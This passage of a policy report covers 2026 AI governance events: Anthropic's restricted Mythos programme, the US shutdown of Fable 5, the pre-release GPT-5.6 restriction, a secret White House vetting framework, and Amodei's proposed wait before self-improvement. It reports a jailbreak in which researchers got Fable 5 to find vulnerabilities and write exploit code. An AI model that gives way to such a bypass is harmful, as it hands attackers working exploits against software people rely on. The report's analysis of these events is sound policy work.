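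Anthropic later extended the programme to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries. Each new member can fix more software, but also adds a way for access to leak. If each organisation had a one-in-a-thousand chance of letting an outsider in, the chance of at least one leak would be about 1% with 10 organisations and 14% with 150. Machine Herald (2026), a machine-written news site, repeats a report that an unauthorised group got access to Mythos. This is weak evidence, but such a leak is plausible.

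On 9 June, nine weeks after the launch of Glasswing, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. It uses the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, with safeguards that block or limit risky uses. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* shows that as of the latest release, in November, the Mythos versions were still available only to vetted organisations. Organisations can now apply for access through standing verification programmes for security teams and life scientists.

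The restriction gave defenders some months to find and fix flaws before Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open model of similar hacking ability, arrived in November. The record level of patching suggests that many software makers used the time, although they also had other AI tools and other reasons to patch. It is less clear how much the programme helped organisations that only install software, such as hospitals.

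### The American restrictions of June 2026

On 12 June, three days after Fable 5 came out, the US government sent Anthropic an export-control directive barring all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including those living in the United States or working for Anthropic. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the order unprecedented. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

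The directive gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said the company had received only verbal evidence. The government had learned that researchers at Amazon could bypass Fable 5's safeguards and get it to identify software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw.

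Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that less capable models, including GPT-5.5 and the open-weight Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model Anthropic tested could reproduce the exploit. If so, the bypass gave attackers almost nothing new. But this is the company's account of its own product, and the government has not published its account. Officials also had some reason to act quickly, because a bypass found within three days of release might have been the first of many.

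Even so, the order went well beyond what the evidence supported. The bypass had little bearing on Mythos 5, whose trusted users already worked with fewer safeguards. The government cut those users off, which interrupted the defensive work that Glasswing was meant to support.

Two weeks later, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to partners the government had approved, the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its release, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). OpenAI agreed and described its participation as voluntary (Fortune, 2026). It also objected that such a process kept the best tools from cyber defenders and should not become the long-term default, as Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports.

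| Model | Restriction | Dates in 2026 | Length | Known effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview and its successors | Vetted organisations only, by Anthropic's choice | From 7 April | Eight months so far | Defenders found and fixed flaws early |
| Claude Fable 5 | Export control, which led to a complete shutdown | 12 June to 1 July | 19 days | A new filter, and more harmless requests blocked |
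| Claude Mythos 5 | The same order | 12 to 26 June for some American organisations, longer for others | At least 14 days | Defenders lost access |
| GPT-5.6 | About 20 approved partners, at the government's request | 26 June to 9 July | 13 days | A later public release; no known change to the model |

The Next Web's *OpenAI wins US clearance for a broad GPT-5.6 rollout* describes weeks of government testing before the Commerce Department approved the release. The OpenAI request was less disruptive because it came before launch, when no customers relied on the model. Anthropic had to withdraw a product already deployed to hundreds of millions of people, even though the government had helped test its safeguards in the weeks before.

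To get Fable 5 back online, Anthropic trained a filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. An older model, Opus 4.8, answers the requests it blocks. The filter also blocks ordinary programming requests more often than before. This is hard to avoid when misuse is rare. Suppose one request in 10,000 is harmful, and a filter blocks 99% of those but also 1% of the rest. Then about 99 of every 100 requests it blocks will be harmless.

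Anthropic pointed out that governments have no agreed standard for when to act on a jailbreak, a technique that gets round a model's safeguards. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, it is drafting one that scores four things:

- how far the jailbreak takes a user beyond existing tools;
- how many kinds of attack it enables;
- how little effort it takes to turn into an attack;
- how easily other people could find it.

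A good standard also has to specify how to combine the scores. By Anthropic's account, the Fable technique was essentially to ask the model to read some code and fix its flaws. It might therefore score high for ease and very low for what it adds to existing tools. Averaging the scores would make the technique look moderately serious, while giving the most weight to what it adds would make it look minor. The second approach seems better, because an easy way to get something already widely available does little harm.

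### The unpublished White House framework

A standing process could have replaced these improvised decisions. The June executive order called for a framework for voluntary testing, and officials met the 1 August deadline. But *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the White House would not disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it.

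*White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reported the planned exemption on 5 August, the day after technology companies met officials at the White House. There are practical reasons for the exemption, since small developers may not be able to afford a long review and Chinese developers can ignore it. But a model's price doesn't reliably indicate how dangerous it is, and open models, unlike closed ones, can't be withdrawn if releasing them turns out to be a mistake.

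Protect Democracy, an American non-profit, requested the records and sued for them. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) reports that the 132 pages the government released in September revealed very little. Officials can reasonably keep test questions secret, since developers could train models on them, but that doesn't justify hiding who makes the decision, how long a review can last or how a company can appeal.

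### The dispute over acting early

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues that demanding strong proof before regulating favours delay. Companies decide what to disclose, some harms are easier to measure than others, and a harm without precedent leaves no record to study. A lack of evidence may therefore mean only that nobody looked. The paper draws a comparison with tobacco and fossil-fuel companies, which called for more research to delay regulation. It recommends that governments start with rules that produce evidence, such as model registration, independent risk assessments, incident reporting and whistleblower protection.

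The argument for acting before the evidence is complete is much stronger for rules that require disclosure than for taking a model away from its users. The events of 2026 support disclosure. Anthropic found its January break-in only when it searched old logs after another company's incident. The government had little evidence when it restricted Fable 5, and the order gave outsiders no more.

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, prefer resilience, meaning a society's ability to withstand and recover from attacks regardless of who has the models. They think attempts to keep a capability from spreading will fail as knowledge spreads and costs fall. Such attempts also concentrate AI in a few companies, so one failure can affect everyone. Models also often lack the context to identify harmful requests. The same marketing email could be honest or fraudulent depending on who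 sends it, so the best place to stop such fraud is the recipient's email system.

The NCSC's advice is close to what they recommend. The speed of open models in catching up also supports their view, because a restriction that loses much of its value within months can't be the main defence. But resilience takes time to build, and hospitals may need years to replace old equipment. Biology is harder still, because nobody can protect a population against a new virus within hours. Glasswing used a temporary restriction to build resilience, so the two approaches can work together when defenders know how to use the extra time.

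Others worry about regulatory capture, in which companies shape rules to protect themselves from competitors. A large developer can afford lawyers, mandatory tests and resident inspectors more easily than a start-up can. It may also gain from describing its own product as dangerously powerful. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) applies this argument to the White House framework, which large companies saw in advance while open-source developers were largely left out. A coalition from the left and right has called for the framework to be published.

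After a September call for a slowdown, David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, asked why AI companies need the government's permission to slow down (Bolt, 2026, *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff*). They don't, and OpenAI had paused some of its own training the month before. But the collective-action problem that Anthropic cited when it changed its policy is a reason to want a common rule. The risk of regulatory capture is a good reason to publish the rules and let outsiders help write them, though it isn't evidence that the warnings are false, especially when a government body such as AISI has confirmed the capabilities in its own tests.

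Much of the disagreement is about whether defenders will use the time a restriction gives them, and what happens if they don't. The case for acting on weak evidence is stronger in biology than in cybersecurity, even though the biological evidence is less certain. The theft of a database is costly, but its owner can recover, whereas an engineered epidemic could kill many people before anyone understood the warning.

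### A wait of 60 to 90 days

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower progress in the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). Its sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November, proposed that a company that trains a model with significantly greater capabilities be required to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to help build more capable models. A qualified government agency could make the wait much longer. The delay is meant to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which each AI system builds a better successor without human involvement or understanding.

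The wait is part of a proposed law that would also require risk assessments, outside testing, and evaluators inside each company who have roughly the same access as employees. Governments could block a release, or even training, through a defined administrative process. Amodei opposes a general pause because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first.

Unlike most of the responses described above, a waiting period doesn't require evidence that a particular model is dangerous. It starts when the model is more capable than the last one, which testers can establish much sooner. AISI published its Zero Energy result 89 days after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, so the result would have come out just before the end of a 90-day wait starting at release, but after the end of a 60-day wait.

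Anthropic itself will wait only 14 days, as an experiment. BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) interprets the difference as a sign of the pressure to keep up with competitors. *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic also delayed the first phase of training its next model from November to January and moved over 100 staff to safety work.

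Several critics replied that these delays are too short. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) and *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimated how much the delays would slow AI development.

| Milestone | Delay from a 60-to-90-day wait | Delay from a 14-day wait |
|---|---|---|
| Full automation of AI research (Lifland) | About 2 months | About 2 weeks |
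| Automation of nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) | 3.5 to 5 months | About 4 weeks |
| Superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) | 126 days, for a 60-day wait | 37 days |

Lifland estimates that Anthropic's six-week training delay would hold back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks this is slightly too low. The estimated delays are short because researchers can carry on with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Lifland also assumes that the longer wait would apply to every small improvement, which favors the proposal. Both estimates rely on a model of AI progress from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so their agreement is weak evidence that either is right.

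Lifland supports the wait but would prefer to pause AI research and negotiate an international slowdown with China. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares Anthropic's 14 days to slowing a car from 90 to 85 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, when the driver should stop. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with Amodei that states should be free to pass stricter laws and that companies should stay liable for harm, but doubts that careful operation can make the risks acceptable. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reports that people outside Anthropic also responded coolly to the proposals.

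In September Amodei had hoped to gain a year or two, but on these estimates the wait would provide only a few months. The wait looks more useful as time for testing. For that, the law would have to specify which tests a company must finish during the wait and what happens if a model fails. Otherwise, the company could let the 60 days pass without testing the model.

### How warnings fail

Often nobody has the authority to act on a warning. OpenAI's staff saw signs of the Hugging Face incident weeks before anyone stopped the test. A developer can avoid this problem by naming, before testing starts, a person who can stop a run or a release without a meeting, and a deputy for weekends. In the Fable case, the government did have a power it could use, but export controls depend on a user's nationality, so it excluded foreigners when its concern was misuse. To act on that kind of concern, a government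 needs a law written for the purpose.

Companies can also move a threshold once a model reaches it, or interpret it in their own favor. Amodei's wait would apply to models with "significantly greater capabilities", so a company could introduce a series of small updates and treat none of them as significant. An outside body could decide what counts as significant, and any change to the definition could apply only to models that the company hasn't started training.

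False alarms damage trust, even when acting on them was right. In the earlier example, the $25 million filter was worth adding at a 5% chance of real danger. A developer that acts on 20 such warnings should expect 19 to be false alarms, and customers and ministers may well ignore the real one. People who issue warnings can reduce this problem by stating how likely they think the danger is and when the restriction will end unless renewed. They should also report afterwards whether the danger was real. The June restrictions had no published end date, so customers couldn't plan for them.

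Outsiders can't check a secret finding. Anthropic at first had to respond to evidence it had been told about but not shown, and organisations are now replacing encryption because of weaknesses that nobody has publicly identified. When a finding must stay secret, a second agency with its own experts can examine it, as Britain's did with the encryption weaknesses. The government can also set a date for publishing the evidence, late enough for defenders to fix the problem first.
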